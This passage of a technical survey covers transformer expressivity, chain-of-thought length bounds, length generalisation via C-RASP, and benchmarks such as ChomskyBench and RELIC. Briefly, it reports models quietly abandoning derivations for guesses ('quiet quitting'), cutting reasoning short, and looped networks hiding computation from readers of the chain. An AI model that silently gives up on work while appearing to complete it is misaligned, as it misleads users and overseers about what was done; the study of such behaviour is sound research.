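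*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) avoids this by storing positions in binary, so that a wrong cell differs from the right one in at least one whole bit. The softmax transformer still writes a number of tokens proportional to the machine's steps, but its depth and width must grow with the logarithm of the longest run it must handle. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, is precise enough for texts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

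A single softmax network can also handle runs of every length. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) builds one that simulates a counter machine, which has a few whole numbers that it can raise, lower and compare with zero. Such machines can compute everything a Turing machine can. Each token in the chain names one of the machine's moves, and a counter's value is its starting value plus all the changes so far. This suits softmax, which can count by averaging.

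To check parity, for example, the network starts with the number of a's in the input and writes "subtract 2" as long as the remainder is positive. It accepts if the remainder is zero. With four a's, it subtracts twice and accepts. With three, the remainder goes from 3 to 1 to −1, where no rule applies, and the network rejects.

Counts ignore order, so without position information these networks can't recognise palindromes, even with a chain of thought. Jiang and colleagues add a fixed pattern of relative positions. The network then writes filler tokens until the length of the text, in binary, encodes where each letter of the input occurs. For a 20-letter word, the text has to reach at least 2²¹ tokens, about two million, before the actual computation starts.

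The construction therefore shows that the simulation is possible, but it is not a practical method. It also assumes that attention scores grow with log n and that the feed-forward part can make perfectly sharp comparisons. Kolaitis and Sengupta list the result under logarithmic precision, whereas Brösamle and Eckstein describe the precision as linear in the Turing machine's running time. The two descriptions agree if the logarithm is taken of the whole text's length, because the chain is exponentially longer than the run it simulates.

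A long chain also fills the context window, although the machine only needs what is on its tape. Brösamle and Eckstein analyse chains with summaries, where the network writes a summary of the current state, drops everything before it and continues from there. The window then only has to be proportional to the tape the machine uses. They tested this by training small transformers to solve Sudokus by trial and backtracking. With summaries, the networks reliably solved very hard puzzles, while networks of the same size that kept the whole chain failed beyond a certain length. Making them larger helped, as the theory with limited precision predicts, while switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers had a negligible effect.

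### Problems that need long chains

These theorems show that chains of certain lengths are sufficient, but shorter chains might also work. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* gives minimum chain lengths, up to constant factors, for transformers with unique hard attention.

| Problem | Tokens needed | Tokens that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| parity of N bits | N | N |
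| middle digit of the product of two N-digit binary numbers | N | N log N |
| median of N numbers | N | N |
| path between two points of a directed graph with V points and E edges | E log V | E log V |

The proof extends Hahn's method, which fixes input symbols until the output depends on only a constant number of the free ones. Each written token then also depends on only a constant number of free symbols, so fixing a few more symbols per token determines the whole chain and therefore the answer. If the chain is much shorter than the input, most symbols are still free when the answer is determined. This is impossible for parity, because changing any one symbol changes the answer.

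Regular languages in AC0 need no chain of thought, while all other regular languages need one at least proportional to the input's length. For multiplying numbers of length N, the school method takes about N² steps, while a method based on the Fourier transform needs a chain of only N log N steps.

The bounds concern the hardest inputs, and they don't carry over to softmax attention, since Chiang and Cholak's softmax network computes parity without writing anything. Trained networks still behaved much as the bounds suggest. In experiments with up to 500 bits, networks learned parity if they wrote the running parity after every bit or every second or third bit, but not if they wrote it much less often. For A₅, the even permutations of five objects, He and colleagues found that networks did no better than guessing unless they wrote the running product after every move.

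### Blank tokens, repeated layers and diffusion

A model can also get extra computation without writing out its reasoning, for example from blank tokens appended to the input, as in the parsing constructions of Jerad and colleagues. The blanks make the computation wider but no deeper. Without them, attention on an input of length n compares only about n² pairs of positions, too few to simulate circuits with, say, n³ gates. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) shows that with polynomially many blanks, transformers recognise exactly the languages in AC0 if their numbers have a fixed number of bits, and exactly those in TC0 if the number of bits grows with log n. With fixed precision, the vectors must get longer as n grows so that the network can tell positions apart. The results hold for both softmax and average hard attention.

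With unique hard attention, a transformer can compute the parity of N bits using N written reasoning tokens, but if those tokens are blank, the number it needs grows faster than any polynomial in N.

Repeating layers adds depth. Svete and colleagues prove that if a block of layers runs about log n times, padded transformers with log precision recognise exactly TC1, the problems that majority circuits of depth proportional to log n can solve. TC1 contains NC1, so such a network can track five objects. Writing log n tokens instead leaves the model in TC0. Each repetition passes on the full vectors at every position, rather than the few bits carried by a written token.

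Repeating a network's layers can also replace part of a written chain. In *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, Zhou and Lu (2026) construct a network that runs its layers L times per token and performs L machine steps for each token it writes. Both the number of tokens and the context window shrink by a factor of L, so with L = 10 a chain of 10,000 tokens becomes one of 1,000. Nine out of ten machine states then exist only inside the network, where nobody can read them, so the length of the visible text is no guide to how much computation took place. The construction assumes that the network's memory already holds the input in the right layout, and Zhou and Lu don't count the computation needed to put it there. They ran no experiments, and they suspect that such networks would be hard to train because ordinary training text gives no feedback on the hidden steps.

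Diffusion language models start from a block of placeholders or random tokens and fill in or revise many positions at once. In masked diffusion, a token stays fixed once the model has filled it in. *LED* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that masked diffusion with blocks of constant size and about log n steps remains within TC0. Models that may rewrite their tokens can solve every problem in NC1, even with a workspace of constant size. This fits Barrington's theorem, which reduces every problem in NC1 to tracking the order of five objects, because a constant amount of memory can hold that order.

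The comparison is uneven, however, because the rewriting model gets polynomially many revisions and the masked model gets only about log n steps. An ordinary transformer with polynomially many tokens can already solve every problem in P. The same paper's training experiments are better evidence that rewriting helps in practice. Adding a draft that the model can revise before it commits to a token raised the average score on eight benchmarks by 11.4 points for one model and 7.7 for another.

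### How errors add up

All these constructions assume that every step is carried out correctly. If a real model gets each step right with probability 99.9%, makes independent errors and never corrects them, it completes 1,000 steps without error about 37% of the time, as with the 1,000-token text earlier. Cutting the error rate tenfold allows tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate. For example, the model has an even chance of finishing about 693 steps at 99.9% accuracy per step, and about 6,931 at 99.99%.

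If the model corrects nine errors in ten, its chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly rises from 37% to about 90%. Voting helps even more if the attempts are independent. With three attempts at every step, the majority is wrong at about three steps in a million, and the model completes all 1,000 steps correctly 99.7% of the time. But if the model misapplies the same rule in every attempt, voting won't correct the error.

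The assumption that errors are independent often fails in the other direction too. Akshit Sinha and colleagues tested it in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (September 2025) by giving models both the plan and the facts they needed, so the models only had to carry out the plan. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when their earlier mistakes were still in the context. Larger models still showed this effect, but models that reasoned before each answer largely avoided it.

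In tests by He and colleagues, Qwen3-32B's accuracy also fell faster than independent errors would predict. The model had to track an object's orientation through a series of rotations, with the result of every rotation listed in the prompt. It was right in 62% of cases with four rotations. If errors were independent, it would have been right in 38% of cases with eight rotations and 24% with twelve, but it was right in only 29% and at most 7.5%.

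Newer models go much further. Three of them solved all five of Lee's 1,000-swap room documents by reasoning alone. A model that averaged one uncorrected error per 1,000 swaps would do this less than 1% of the time, so these three either made far fewer errors or corrected them.

### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models did well with a few disks, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Near that size they also wrote less reasoning, although they had tokens left. Including the algorithm in the prompt did not prevent the collapse.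 The paper concluded that these models are limited in exact computation and do not use explicit algorithms consistently.

Alex Lawsen replied the same month that the design of the tests explained much of the result. Long lists of moves could exceed the models' output limits, and some models wrote that they were cutting the list short for this reason. In another puzzle, River Crossing, the larger versions had no solution, yet the scoring counted the models' answers to them as failures. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves, rather than a written list of them, several models did well on towers they had reportedly failed.

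The objection about River Crossing is right for the unsolvable versions. The objection about output limits is weaker for towers of medium height, since ten disks take 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens at ten tokens per move. A correct program shows that a model knows the algorithm, but the original test measured whether the model could carry it out step by step.

Each move in the Tower of Hanoi is easy to find, so the difficulty is mostly in avoiding mistakes. Each disk corresponds to a binary digit, with the smallest disk on the right, and move m shifts the disk whose digit changes from 0 to 1 when the count goes from m − 1 to m. Going from 1011 to 1100 changes the third digit from the right to 1, so move 12 shifts the third-smallest disk. But the number of moves roughly doubles with every added disk. A solver that gets each move right with probability 99% completes five disks 73% of the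 time, seven disks 28%, eight disks 8% and ten disks 0.003%. Its accuracy appears to collapse even though its skill at each move stays the same, so the collapse by itself is weak evidence of a failure to reason. The drop in the amount of reasoning the models write is harder to explain this way, because it suggests that they stopped working through the problem early.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues showed that language models can complete far longer runs with enough checking. They solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model made a single move from the current position, so earlier mistakes could not pile up in the context. The system chose each move by a vote over repeated calls. It also supplied the strategy and divided up the work, so the result shows reliable execution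 rather than an ability to find a plan.

### Taking the chain of thought away

He et al. asked in September 2026 when a model can do without its chain of thought. They define the *ceiling* of a task as the best accuracy that any circuit of constant depth and polynomial size, with majority gates, can reach on it. If a row of dots that carries no information about the chain replaces a model's finished chain, the model has to compute its answer in a single forward pass over the question and the dots. That pass is a circuit of this kind, so its accuracy can't exceed the ceiling, however the model was trained. For the same reason, if a model exceeds the ceiling with its chains, no such circuit can convincingly imitate them.

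For long lists of permutations from A₅, the highest possible accuracy is 1 in 60, the same as guessing, if TC0 ≠ NC1. The small networks that had solved these lists by writing out the running product scored between 1.5% and 1.9% when filler or random tokens replaced those products. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer did not change this pattern.

A model can fall far below its ceiling, however. Deleting the chain also reduced networks to guessing on a task that amounts to adding numbers modulo 60, where the ceiling is 100%, although networks trained to answer without a chain solved it. Qwen3 models without their chain scored at most 3% on lists of four moves, including lists from the easy tasks. A theorem about ever longer inputs can't explain failures on such short lists, so these failures reflect how the models were trained.

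The ceiling on mathematics problems is unknown, but the same experiment shows how much the models depend on their written reasoning. Replacing that reasoning with filler lowered the accuracy of four open models by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, though they still solved between 13% and 33% of them. On the harder 2024 AIME problems, Qwen3-32B lost 82 points.

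Shuffling the sentences of a chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. This doesn't mean that the order was irrelevant when the model wrote them. By then the chain usually states the answer somewhere, and the model only has to find that sentence. Shuffling individual tokens was as harmful as deleting the chain. When Qwen3-32B had only the first part of its chain on the 2024 AIME problems, its accuracy closely followed how often that part already contained the answer:

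| Part of the chain kept | Answer already stated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15.8% | 13.3% |
| 50% | 38.3% | 33.3% |
| 75% | 68.3% | 60.0% |

The theorems don't require the chain to describe accurately, or even readably, how the model reached its answer. They do have implications for automatic graders that read a chain in one pass. Such a grader can check the eight tokens for 1011 all at once, because each follows from the input and the earlier tokens by the same short procedure. If a chain skips the intermediate steps and gives only its conclusion, checking it in one pass is as hard as solving the problem in one pass.

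## Training on short strings and testing on longer ones

A network that is right on every string of the lengths it trained on may have learned a general procedure, or only something that works at those lengths. The usual way to find out is to test it on longer strings. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, did this with 20,910 models on 15 tasks, training them on inputs of 1 to 40 symbols and testing them on inputs of 41 to 500. Each network read the input followed by blank tokens and had to output one symbol at each blank. Its score was the average percentage of correct output symbols, and an architecture counted as solving a task if its best run scored at least 90%.

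The experiments covered simple recurrent networks, LSTMs, transformers, and recurrent networks with a trainable stack or tape. The table shows how many tasks each architecture solved.

| Network | Regular (4 tasks) | Context-free (4 tasks) | Context-sensitive (7 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| LSTM | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Recurrent network with a stack | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Recurrent network with a tape | 4 | 3 | 4 |
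| Transformer | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The recurrent networks' results nearly match the Chomsky hierarchy. To reverse a string, the network with a stack pushed every symbol onto the stack and then popped them one by one, as a stack automaton would. Outside the regular tasks, the LSTM succeeded only at sorting a list of numbers from 1 to 5, which just requires counting how often each number occurs.

Transformers' results don't follow the hierarchy. They also solved the sorting task, with 91.9% accuracy, but scored 52% on parity, which is no better than guessing. The only regular task they solved was deciding whether the first and last symbols of a string agree.

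The Chomsky hierarchy suits machines that read one symbol at a time, as recurrent networks do. Adding a stack or tape to a recurrent network gives it the kind of memory used at a higher level of the hierarchy. A transformer works in a fixed number of parallel rounds, so it can count easily but has difficulty following a long chain of states.

### Short programs as predictors

In 2021, Gail Weiss and colleagues proposed RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to what a transformer's attention and feed-forward layers can do. Hattie Zhou and colleagues later worked with RASP-L, a version that restricts the use of position numbers. They conjectured that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that a short RASP-L program can solve. Experiments supported the conjecture, but RASP-L had no complete definition, so nobody could prove that a task had no RASP-L solution.

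Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, made the conjecture precise with C-RASP, the counting language from the section on brackets. This program recognises strings with more a's than b's:

```
A(i) := number of positions j ≤ i that hold an a
B(i) := number of positions j ≤ i that hold a b
M(i) := B(i) + 1 ≤ A(i)
```

Every line has a value at every position i, and the program accepts the string if the last line is true at the last position. On `abbaa` it runs as follows:

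| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | a | b | b | a | a |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| M | true | false | false | false | true |

Nothing in the program depends on the length of the string. Programs may also use periodic tests, such as whether a position is even, and refer to symbols a short, fixed distance away, such as the one just before.

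Huang and colleagues proved that an idealised learner generalises on every task that a C-RASP program can solve. For each length n, the learner considers all networks that are right on every input up to length n/2 and picks one with nearly the lowest penalty. The penalty rises with the number of layers and heads, the precision, the size of the weights and the strength of attention between distant positions. For these tasks, the penalty stays below a fixed limit for all n, and only finitely many procedures fit under that limit. Each wrong procedure makes a mistake at some length, so once the training inputs are long enough, the learner has discarded all the wrong ones. The proof doesn't give the length at which this happens, and real training doesn't search for networks in this way.

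The prediction nevertheless held for trained networks. Huang and colleagues found C-RASP programs for 13 of 17 regular languages and proved that the other four have none. Networks trained on strings of up to 50 symbols still worked on strings of 101 to 150 symbols for the 13 languages, but failed for the other four. One of the four is the set of strings of a, b and e in which the last symbol other than e is b. A two-state automaton can recognise this language, but counts of earlier symbols do not determine which came last.

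*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that decides whether any given regular language has a C-RASP program. For example, the language of strings built from the blocks `ab` and `bbaa` has one, but the similar language built from `ab` and `aabb` does not.

The difference is easier to see if each string is read as a path, with a as a step up and b as a step down. In the first language, every dip below the starting level goes down exactly two steps and then straight back up. A program can check this by comparing how often the path steps down to level −1 from above with how often it reaches level −2. In the second language, a peak may be one or two steps high, so counts like these are not enough to decide whether a string belongs. For example, the paths of `aabbaabb` and `abaababb` reach every level equally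 often, but only the first string is in the language.

Yang, Veseli and colleagues then trained transformers on 125 regular languages, using strings of up to 50 symbols. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training lengths for languages with a C-RASP program and fell quickly for the others. They chose each network's settings by its accuracy on the longest test strings and plotted the best run, so the curves show what training can achieve, and a typical run may do worse.

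### Nested counts and layers

Some programs count the positions where another count meets a condition. The two-layer method for balanced brackets does this and has depth 2, while the program for "more a's than b's" has depth 1.

In *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025) proved that a transformer with k layers can recognise a language if and only if the language has a C-RASP program of depth k. The theorem applies to transformers that have no position information and round their numbers everywhere except inside attention sums. They also proved that each additional layer lets these transformers recognise new languages.

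Each test language consists of strings with a fixed number of alternating blocks of a's and b's, such as `aabbba`, which has three. For these experiments, the theory predicts that k layers are enough for k + 2 blocks but not for k + 3. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Blocks | Layers needed, according to the theory | One layer fewer | That number of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 22 | 100 |
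| 6 | 4 | 37 | 100 |
| 8 | 6 | 75 | 95 |
| 10 | 8 | 77 | 96 |
| 12 | 10 | 27 | 62 |

The prediction is precise when there are few blocks. With 12 blocks, even a ten-layer model reached only 62%. Suitable weights exist, but training did not find them.

### Copying with and without repeated symbols

Suppose a network has to copy `dacb` and has written `da` so far. It can find the `a` in the original and write the symbol after it, `c`. Two attention layers are enough to do this. In the first, each position fetches the symbol just before it. In the second, the network finds the position whose fetched symbol matches the one it has just written and copies the symbol there. Researchers call this mechanism an induction head. It finds its place by matching symbols, so it works equally well in a longer string.

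In `abac`, one `a` comes before `b` and the other before `c`, so the network must determine which `a` it has reached. Comparing the last two symbols solves this case, but with a fixed alphabet, a long enough string must repeat some sequence of any given length. The network could instead look back by exactly the length of the string, but that distance did not occur in training if the string is longer than all the training strings.

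Huang and colleagues prove that no network covered by their guarantee can copy arbitrary strings. They cut the input into two halves of N symbols and give each half to a different person. Such a network uses the first half mostly through counts, so about C log N bits from the first person, where C is a constant, are enough for the second person to run the network on the second half. If each half has a million binary symbols, that is about 20C bits. But to copy the string, the second person would need all million bits. The same method shows that these networks cannot add n-digit numbers. In their experiments, networks copied longer strings well if no symbol occurred twice and poorly otherwise.

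Strings without repeated symbols can't be longer than their alphabet, so a guarantee that covers arbitrarily long strings of this kind needs an alphabet that grows with string length. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an extension of C-RASP that provides such a guarantee.

### How long the training strings must be

Ideally, we could compute a sufficient training length from the size of the program to be learned. Only finitely many programs have a given size, and any two that define different languages classify some string differently. Training strings are long enough once they include such a string for every such pair. In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) showed that a bound on this length is computable if and only if an algorithm can decide whether two programs define the same language. For C-RASP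 programs of depth 1, they obtained a bound that grows with the square of the largest constant in the program.

At depth 2 no computable bound exists, as Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*. The reason is that such programs can check multiplication. Consider the string

`xxx zzzyZZZY zzzyZZZY`

Suppose a string contains a block of three x's, two y's, and two blocks of three z's, one lowercase and one uppercase. A program can use running counts to check that each block of z's is as long as the block of x's. The total number of z's is then the number of x's times the number of y's. Such checks can be combined into a program that accepts at least one string exactly when a given polynomial equation has a solution in non-negative whole numbers. No algorithm can decide for every equation whether it has such a solution, so none can decide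 for every pair of programs whether they define the same language.

In the worst case, the necessary training length therefore grows faster than any computable function of program size. But many programs, such as the one for majority, need only short strings.

If the transformer also rounds inside attention, a bound exists, but it is exponential. The program "there are exactly 1,000,000 a's" is short, because the number takes only 20 bits to write. But a learner trained only on strings shorter than 1,000,000 symbols can't distinguish the language it defines from one that contains no strings.

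Program size also helps resolve an apparent counterexample to the conjecture. The language of strings with an even number of a's, and at most 100 of them, has a C-RASP program, which checks whether the number of a's is 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 100. Yet transformers fail to generalise on it. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note that this program has to list 51 cases, while a program for "more than 100 a's" only has to store the number 100, which takes seven bits. They prove that a number of examples exponential in the program's size is enough for generalisation. When the limit k replaces 100, their bound is exponential in k for the parity language but only polynomial in k for "more than k a's", which their networks learned almost perfectly. Because this is only an upper bound, it doesn't show that parity needs so many examples,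 but it does remove the contradiction with the conjecture. The sensitivity of parity is a separate reason to expect failure.

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, prove that longer training strings can exponentially reduce the number of examples needed, up to a length at which most strings are informative. For example, a random string of 15 letters has about a three-in-a-million chance of containing all 15 letters of an alphabet, so a training set of such short strings would have to be enormous to include even one member of the language of strings that do. A random string of 60 letters has about a 78% chance. Their experiments on this language and two other kinds of task showed the same pattern. The constants in their formulas are too large to give realistic numbers for a particular model.

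Work on addition from 2021 also points to a threshold in length. According to Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters could not add 20-digit numbers after training on 15-digit ones, but training on 30-digit numbers was enough for them to add 60-digit ones. Adding more data beyond a certain amount made little difference. Addition has no C-RASP program, but the success at 60 digits is consistent with the theorem by Huang and colleagues, which doesn't rule out that a network can handle twice the training length on such a task.

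### Weak points in the experiments

The Chomsky hierarchy classifies languages by the machines that recognise them, but Delétang and colleagues tested networks on turning one string into another. In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) argue that such tests give evidence about a hierarchy of functions rather than languages. They instead trained networks to decide whether a string belongs to a language, using 18 different languages.

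Training a recogniser requires examples of strings outside the language, and random strings are often too easy to reject. If the language is `01` repeated any number of times, a random string has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of breaking the pattern within its first ten symbols, so a network could reject nearly all random strings without checking the rest. Butoi and colleagues therefore made about half of their negative examples by changing a few symbols in a valid string. On the two languages they examined, the transformer performed worst on strings one or two changes away from a valid one.

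Their training strings had up to 40 symbols and their test strings up to 500. They also separated two questions that experiments often mix. To see how an architecture generalises by default, they decided when to stop training using only strings of up to 40 symbols. To see whether it can learn a general solution at all, they made that decision using strings of up to 80 symbols and reported the best of 40 runs. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

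| Language | Transformer, default (mean) | Transformer, best run | LSTM, best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and last symbols agree | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| More 1s than 0s | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Two kinds of bracket, at most three deep | 70 | 82 | 98 |
| `01` repeated | 72 | 86 | 100 |
| Parity | 56 | 60 | 100 |
| Correct binary additions | 64 | 88 | 92 |
| Correct binary multiplications | 70 | 92 | 92 |

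Butoi and colleagues found that the recurrent networks' worst errors on addition were all correctly formatted sums with wrong results. A network can therefore score 92% largely by checking the format, so the high scores in the last two rows don't mean that the networks can do arithmetic. Even this improved test contains many easy negatives.

Scoring matters in the other experiments too. Delétang and colleagues counted correct symbols, whereas Huang and colleagues counted a string as correct only if every answer was right. The second rule is much stricter on long strings, because the chance of at least one mistake grows with the number of answers.

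Position information can also cause failures that have little to do with the task. Delétang and colleagues compared the first-layer activations of a transformer trained to reverse strings of up to 40 symbols. The activations for strings of 50 symbols looked similar to those for 40, but those for 150 were completely different. They suspect that the later layers then receive inputs unlike any from training. Huang and colleagues avoid untrained position vectors by starting each short string at a random position within a longer window. This trains every vector, though the network still never sees two symbols farther apart than the training strings allow. Yang, Veseli and colleagues left out position information. They also put a separator after each symbol and had the network give the automaton's state only at the separators, so that it could not just read the state off the latest symbol.

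### From small networks to pretrained models

Most of these networks are tiny; those of Butoi and colleagues have about 64,000 parameters. A pretrained language model, by contrast, has already been trained on long texts, so few positions are new to it, and it may already have learned to copy and to look things up. "Longer than in training" is also hard to define for such a model, because its training text may contain examples of the task at unknown lengths.

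The guarantee by Huang and colleagues applies only to transformers trained from scratch with absolute position vectors or none, while many deployed models use rotary positions. The result that deeper transformers can recognise more languages does extend to rotary positions. Jobanputra, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?*, use C-RASP with position information to study what pretraining changes. They note that this version of C-RASP accounts for transformers' persistent errors in remembering the last value written, the task behind the language of strings whose last symbol other than e is b.

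The results on small networks are therefore more useful for ranking tasks by difficulty than for predicting the length at which a model will fail. If a task has no C-RASP program, a pretrained model's success on moderately long strings is weak evidence of success on longer ones. The results for the Olmo models in the section on swaps fit such a ranking. The models did well on overwriting variables, which has no C-RASP program, but could not track exchanges, which are even harder.

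Writing out the reasoning makes each step easier, but a longer input usually needs a longer chain of reasoning, which may exceed the lengths seen in training. The model must also keep track of its position in the input. This is hard when computing a running parity, because every short pattern in a string of 0s and 1s soon repeats. The same repetition occurs in the copying task on which small transformers fail to generalise to longer strings.

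## Giving recent language models a grammar and testing them on it

The networks in the last section each learned one language from examples. A pretrained model can instead be given a language's rules in its prompt and apply them to a new string. The published scores on the two main benchmarks of this ability, ChomskyBench and RELIC, are for models from 2024 and 2025. They are out of date for the best models, but they show which changes make the task harder.

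### ChomskyBench

*Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (Dong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces 115 tasks covering every level of the hierarchy. It separates the context-free languages that a deterministic stack automaton can recognise from those that need nondeterminism. In a recognition task, the model decides whether a string such as `aaabbb` belongs to a language. In a generation task, it writes a string of a given size, such as the member of aⁿbⁿ with n = 5.

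The model usually has to report details of a machine's run as well. One example provides the rules of a linear-bounded machine for even-length palindromes and the input `abba`. The model must give the number of steps, the final state and the number of marks of two kinds on the tape. An answer is correct only if every part is right. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with one attempt per task.

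| Model | Regular | Context-free, deterministic | Context-free, nondeterministic | Context-sensitive | Recursively enumerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 33 | 21 | 29 | 25 | 22 |
| GPT-5 | 25 | 7 | 19 | 21 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 | 10 | 29 | 14 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25 | 14 | 14 | 4 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 13 | 17 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33 | 21 | 24 | 7 | 13 |
| Kimi K2 | 29 | 17 | 24 | 11 | 17 |
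| Llama 4 Maverick | 17 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 42 | 21 | 19 | 14 | 13 |
| Qwen3-30B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 8 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6 | 18 | 22 | 9 | 10 |
| Mean | 22 | 13 | 16 | 10 | 11 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that accuracy strictly follows the hierarchy, with a sharp drop from context-free to context-sensitive languages, but the mean scores support only a weaker claim. Regular tasks were the easiest on average, but GPT-5 did worst on deterministic context-free tasks and DeepSeek V3.1 did worst on regular ones. One task accounts for three to five points of the score at each level, so many of the differences are small.

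The published average scores for eleven of the twelve models need correcting. Each is the number of correct answers divided by 115, but the scores by level imply that 125 tasks were graded. Dividing by 125 lowers o3's average from 28% to 26%.

The palindrome example is also faulty because it gives two rules for the same state and symbol. Under one, the machine keeps moving right, and under the other, it writes a mark and turns back. The rules therefore don't determine how many steps the machine will take. If other tasks have similar faults, some of the models' failures are due to errors in the benchmark.

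Accuracy fell steeply on longer inputs. It was also usually lower on tasks where a model reasoned for longer, but this doesn't show that longer reasoning lowers accuracy, because hard tasks cause both long reasoning and errors. Dong and colleagues made a more direct comparison by running DeepSeek V3.1 with and without its thinking mode. Thinking raised its accuracy on regular tasks from 6% to 21% but lowered it slightly at every other level.

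Repeated attempts helped more. With 32 attempts per task and no thinking mode, DeepSeek V3.1 found the right answer at least once on 39% of tasks, but a majority vote was right on only 17%. Benefiting fully from the extra attempts would require a checker that can pick out the right answer.

### RELIC

Petty, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RELIC*, tested recognition alone, using 200 randomly generated context-free grammars. This is a small part of one, shortened from a published example:

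```
S   → NT5 NT2
NT5 → NT0 NT5
NT5 → t23
NT0 → t24  or  t30
NT2 → t4
```

The string `t30 t24 t24 t23 t4` is in the language. NT5 produces the first four symbols by using its recursive rule three times, and NT2 produces the last. GPT-4.1-mini found this derivation among many irrelevant rules.

The full grammars had up to 500 rules that combine two grammar symbols, and the strings had up to 50 symbols. Guessing gives a score of 50% because the score weights valid and invalid strings equally. Petty and colleagues ran the OpenAI models in April and May 2025.

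| Model | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| o3 | 70.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 63.4 |
| o4-mini | 59.2 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 54.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 48.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 48.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.9 |

Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of combining rules. With nearly 500 rules, every model was at or below chance. Accuracy also dropped quickly as strings got longer, most steeply somewhere between 5 and 15 symbols, depending on the model. The invalid strings were the easy kind, made of random symbols. Invalid strings one change away from a valid one would probably lower the scores further.

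To see how the models reached their answers, Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the written reasoning of the GPT-4.1 models into derivations and guesses. GPT-5 agreed with human judges on 83% of a sample of 62 answers. The models often tried to derive short strings from the rules, but as strings got longer, they increasingly guessed from features such as length. The number of reasoning tokens rose to about 10% of the limit, then fell at about the string length where the models began mostly guessing.

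The reasoning of o3 and o4-mini is hidden, but their token counts followed the same pattern. Petty and colleagues infer that these models also switched to guessing, which they call "quiet quitting". The fall in accuracy towards chance supports this inference. Correct shortcuts, such as rejecting a string because it contains one impossible symbol, could also have produced short rejections, but they would not have lowered accuracy.

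It is less clear whether the models could have succeeded by continuing. The standard parsing method tries every way to split every substring in two. There are 20 such splits for a string of 5 symbols, 560 for 15 and 20,825 for 50. With 500 rules to try at each split, the longest strings need about ten million checks, far too many to write out. A good search can skip most of these checks, but the model has to work out how to do such a search.

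### Later tests with larger grammars and deeper nesting

Li, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs*, gave models a grammar for a small robot-control language with loops and conditions. They replaced familiar keywords such as `loop` with meaningless ones such as `v_xkqm`. The table gives results in per cent for five of the ten models they tested, on 200 examples per task with up to ten levels of nesting.

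| Model | Judges validity correctly | Valid program for a goal | Valid program from instructions | Program from instructions has the right structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.0 | 100 | 68.5 | 39.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 83.5 | 100 | 65.0 | 6.0 |
| GLM 4.7 | 65.0 | 74.5 | 44.5 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 92.0 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 19.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.0 | 95.5 | 38.0 | 10.0 |

In the second column, a model can choose a simple program as long as it reaches the goal. Detailed instructions specify how deeply the program must be nested, and fewer of the resulting programs are valid. Qwen3-235B was the best at judging whether programs were valid but far from the best at writing them.

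In further tests on one model, Mimo-V2-flash, the share of valid programs fell from 42% at depth 2 to 10% at depth 20, and the share with the right structure fell from 39% to 0.5%. Li and colleagues also conclude that models rely on familiar keywords, but restoring the keywords raised this model's share of valid programs only from 21.5% to 24.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

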